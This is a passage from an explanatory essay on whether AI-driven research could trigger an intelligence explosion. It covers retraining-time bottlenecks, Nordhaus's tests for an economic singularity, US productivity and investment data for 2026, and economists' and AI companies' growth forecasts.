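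Chips have the longest delays. AI can design a better chip in less time, but a factory still has to make it, and a company has to find a site and electricity for the computers. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Physical research can also be slow to speed up. Testing whether a robot's joints last a year takes about a year, unless somebody finds a reliable way to wear them out faster. These delays matter more for hardware and robots than for algorithms, which researchers can test on computers they already have.

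If rounds have a minimum length and each one improves capability by a constant percentage, growth eventually becomes exponential. The growth rate might still be very high. With a gain of 10 per cent per round, six-month rounds increase capability by 21 per cent a year, while one-week rounds increase it about 140-fold.

Ord therefore thinks an explosion could pass through several phases. Growth would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, continue at a fast exponential rate once the rounds stopped getting shorter, and slow as capability approached some limit. The important unknown is how short the rounds become, and Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

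### Retraining each new model

The best-studied minimum is the time needed to train a model from scratch. Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) put this at about three months for a leading model. If every generation took another three months to train, there could be no singularity.

Davidson replies that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, they can train an equally capable model with half the computation, and so in about half the time.

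Retraining slows acceleration but doesn't stop it. Under Davidson's central assumptions, efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which corresponds to λ − β = 0.2. Doubling the pace of the whole loop also requires halving the training time, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. This raises the total from about five to six, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In a more extreme scenario, where one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the number to two.

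The delay is greater if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Davidson also ran a simple simulation of that case, with software already improving about ten times faster than in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the equations.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace of software progress | Without retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
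|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, Forethought considers an explosion in under 10 months unlikely without extreme assumptions. The simulation leaves out improvements that don't require retraining, such as better prompts and scaffolds, so actual progress could be faster. But it also lets the effective length of training shrink towards zero, which Ord doubts is possible. Forethought and Ord could both be right if training time falls from months to days and then stops falling. Retraining would then delay the acceleration at first and eventually end it, possibly after very large gains.

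The reply is weaker if the benefit of better algorithms depends on the scale of training. Davidson assumes that an efficiency gain is worth as much in a short training run as in a long one. But a shorter run on the same computers uses less computing power, and many of the best algorithms may then lose part of their advantage. In the extreme case C = min(A, T) · T, once algorithms are no longer the limit, halving the computing power of a run cuts capability to a quarter, and no improvement in algorithms can restore it.

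## What economic data show so far

AI companies buy chips, hire staff and sell products, all of which appear in economic statistics, so economists can look there for early signs that growth is about to take off. The best-known attempt is William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), which derives a set of tests from growth theory and applies them to American data. Nordhaus, an economist, circulated a first version in 2015, and the published version is Nordhaus (2021). To date a singularity, he counts growth above 20 per cent a year as one, so his tests concern the speed of economic growth rather than machine intelligence.

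### Faster growth through spending or through production

Growth could rise because people spend a larger share of their money on whatever improves fastest. Nordhaus imagines an economy that makes only information and handicrafts. Productivity grows quickly in information and hardly at all in handicrafts. If the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is below 1, spending shifts towards handicrafts and growth slows, as in Baumol's cost disease. If σ is above 1, spending shifts towards information, and growth rises towards the rate of productivity growth in information. Growth can't exceed that rate, so changes in spending alone can't produce a singularity.

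Changes in production can. Suppose that

Y = F(A · K, L)

where A now measures how much work each unit of capital does and grows at a constant rate h. If σ between capital and labour is below 1, output growth eventually falls to the growth rate of the workforce, however fast computers improve. If σ is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent, output becomes proportional to A · K, and

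growth rate of Y = h + s · Y/K − δ

Because Y/K rises with A, the growth rate keeps rising. Output stays finite at every date, so this is a Type I explosion.

In Nordhaus's simulation, the workforce is constant, A grows by 10 per cent a year and σ is 1.25. Growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent, and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, but their wages rise faster and faster.

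The timing depends heavily on σ. If σ is 1.25, effective capital per worker (A · K/L) has to rise almost 8,000-fold to raise capital's share from 40 to 80 per cent. If σ is 2, it has to rise only 36-fold.

### What Nordhaus found

To test the demand side, Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information goods and services, such as telephones and internet access, gained share as they got cheaper, but he found no consistent evidence that σ was above 1 for them.

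He had six tests for the supply side:

| What he measured | Sign of a coming takeoff | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to tell |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Rising about 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| Capital relative to output | Rising faster and faster | Falling slowly since 1960 |
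| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rising, if statistics miss gains from computing | No broad acceleration |

Only two of Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity were positive, those of capital's share and information capital, and both only weakly. He extended the trends linearly and calculated that capital's share would reach 80 per cent around 2100, while information capital would take more than a century to reach that level. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

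The assumption that capital's share rises in a straight line is the weakest step. In his own simulation, the growth of effective capital accelerates, so capital's share also rises faster for much of the way. If the model is right and σ is above 1, 2100 is probably too late an estimate. If σ is 1 or below, the model can't explain why the share is rising, so the estimate has no basis.

### The same measures in late 2026

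Productivity growth has improved since Nordhaus wrote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, shows output per hour in American non-farm business growing at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly figures are unreliable, though. The first estimate for that quarter was 3.6 per cent. The Bureau must also have revised down its figure for the third quarter of 2025, which it put at 5.2 per cent earlier in 2026, because the December release describes 4.9 per cent as the highest rate since 2020.

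Productivity growth looks less dramatic over longer periods. Output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2 per cent since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a slump, but it isn't unusually fast by post-war standards.

Capital's share has kept rising. Labour's share of output was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the same release, the lowest since the series began in 1947. At the pace Nordhaus measured, the remaining 47.3 per cent would reach 80 per cent in about 70 years, at almost the same date as his. But that remainder includes depreciation and interest as well as profits, and profits can rise for reasons unrelated to automation. Nordhaus warned that economists didn't understand why the share was rising.

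Investment in computing has changed the most. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle as of June 2026:

| Year | Spending | Relative to US GDP | Relative to US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% | 7.1% |
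| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% | 13.7% |

Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 per cent of GDP in the late 1990s. The comparison with the American economy is rough because the companies also spend abroad and build things like warehouses.

Nordhaus's test concerns the whole stock of capital, which changes more slowly than yearly spending. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, last updated on 1 July 2026, finds that information-processing equipment has only returned to its early-2000s share of business equipment. Software and research make up a growing share of business assets, in line with their earlier trend.

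The Stanford tracker follows 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's. It rates six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and finds nothing decisive overall. The two rated as strong evidence are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both ratings need care because the tracker compares recent figures with each indicator's trend level in 2010. An indicator that continues an old upward trend can count as strong evidence even if AI has had no effect on it.

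The Stanford economists dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output because they think the ratio could fall in a takeoff, as each machine produces more. This fits Nordhaus's equations, in which unadjusted capital falls relative to output once output is proportional to A · K, while capital adjusted for quality stops rising relative to output.

None of the 12 indicators covers consumer spending. The closest recent figure is Jones and Tonetti's estimate that income from computers is about 3 per cent of national income, less than at the height of the internet boom. It does not suggest that demand is shifting towards information fast enough to raise growth.

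### Evidence from firms and workers

National averages can hide large changes in a few firms. Fortune (2026) reported in February that economist Erik Brynjolfsson sees a productivity revival under way. He finds that many businesses still use AI very little, while a small group uses AI agents to automate whole processes and finishes in hours what used to take weeks. If this pattern is typical, much of AI's effect on output may still be to come, but a few enthusiastic users are a poor guide to what other firms will achieve.

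The evidence from the job market is mixed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an American study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar fall, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

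Investors seem to expect much larger productivity gains from AI than firms have seen so far. Wachter and Wachter calculate that planned AI spending makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. They find that this implies far larger gains for the economy than studies of tasks and firms do, including a 2026 study by Yotzov and co-authors that surveyed more than 5,000 executives. Their calculation assumes that companies invest rationally, and it reflects companies' expectations, which may be wrong. Building data centres raises GDP whether or not AI makes anyone more productive, and it accounted for about a fifth of American GDP growth over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025.

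### What the growth forecasts assume

Most economists expect capable AI but fairly ordinary growth. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and the public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 per cent growth a year, slightly above official projections. Even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, experts expected growth of only about 4 per cent, and economists 3.5 per cent.

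The computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon, whom Nordhaus quotes, held this combination of views in 1965. He wrote that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but expected no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus thinks growth probably would accelerate if Simon were right about computers. Karger and colleagues find that experts today disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

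AI company staff who speak publicly often predict much higher growth. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who predicts 10 to 15 per cent, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which has a figure of 30 per cent or more. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to plan for the economy to double more than once during the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 per cent a year. They also cite Tom Cunningham's collection of forecasts for 2025 to 2035, in which people who work in AI commonly predict double-digit growth.

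| Growth a year | Who gives this figure | What models need to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5% | Moll and Imas, as a baseline; experts in Karger and colleagues, if AI progress is rapid (about 4%) | Slow adoption, or human tasks that still limit output |
| 10–15% | Amodei; Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030 | AI takes over much of cognitive work within a few years and mostly replaces workers |
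| 30% or more | Aschenbrenner; Erdil and Besiroglu, as about an even chance this century given AI that can do nearly all work | Machines replace nearly all labour and multiply quickly, or output and research speed each other up |

The model behind Anthropic's scenarios has the most clearly stated assumptions. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI can do only cognitive work, robots don't improve rapidly, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI does 4 per cent of all tasks by 2030 in the modest scenario, 12 per cent in the substantial one and nearly a third in the extreme one. GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 and 32 per cent higher, respectively, than it would be without AI. Growth reaches 15 per cent a year only in the extreme scenario, where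 unemployment is nearly 12 per cent. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios.

If a third of tasks became free, output would more than double under the bottleneck formula with σ at 0.5. The gain in the extreme scenario is much smaller, partly because AI still needs capital, which the economy can't expand quickly, and because displaced workers take time to find other jobs.

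Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes self-improving AI as the likely cause of its extreme scenario, but its model takes AI's abilities as given and can't produce a singularity. The 15 per cent growth in that scenario comes almost entirely from machines replacing workers in production. Faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back.

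### What the statistics could miss

Data up to 2026 can't show which of Anthropic's scenarios is closest to reality, because almost all the difference between them comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues point out that AI's small effects so far could mean either that it will never matter much to the economy or that a much larger change has just begun.

Most of Nordhaus's tests are also designed to detect one kind of growth explosion, in which capital replaces labour. If automated research instead made productivity (A) rise faster and faster in the ordinary production function, Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α), growth would explode while capital's share of income stayed at α. The productivity test would detect this, but the test of capital's share would not. Nearly every test could also be positive without an intelligence explosion if firms built huge numbers of robots no smarter than people.

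An intelligence explosion might not show up in any of these tests at first. Suppose an AI company develops a model that makes the company's research ten times as productive, and doesn't release it for six months. Statisticians generally value a firm's in-house research at what it costs, so GDP would include the salaries and chips but not the improvement. Even after the company started selling the model, the effect on GDP could be small because AI makes up such a small part of the economy. The effect could also be delayed if the gain in capability were narrow rather than broad, a distinction Cunningham and colleagues draw, because a system could become much better at AI research without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Measures of progress inside AI companies could therefore show an intelligence explosion well before national accounts do.

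Financial markets might also react early, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, which pushes interest rates up. Real interest rates are mild evidence of a transformation, according to the Stanford tracker. But rates also rise for other reasons, and they might barely move even if investors expected a boom. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth is expected to average about 7 per cent a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets rises by only about half a percentage point, because the boom is so uncertain that people still want to hold them.
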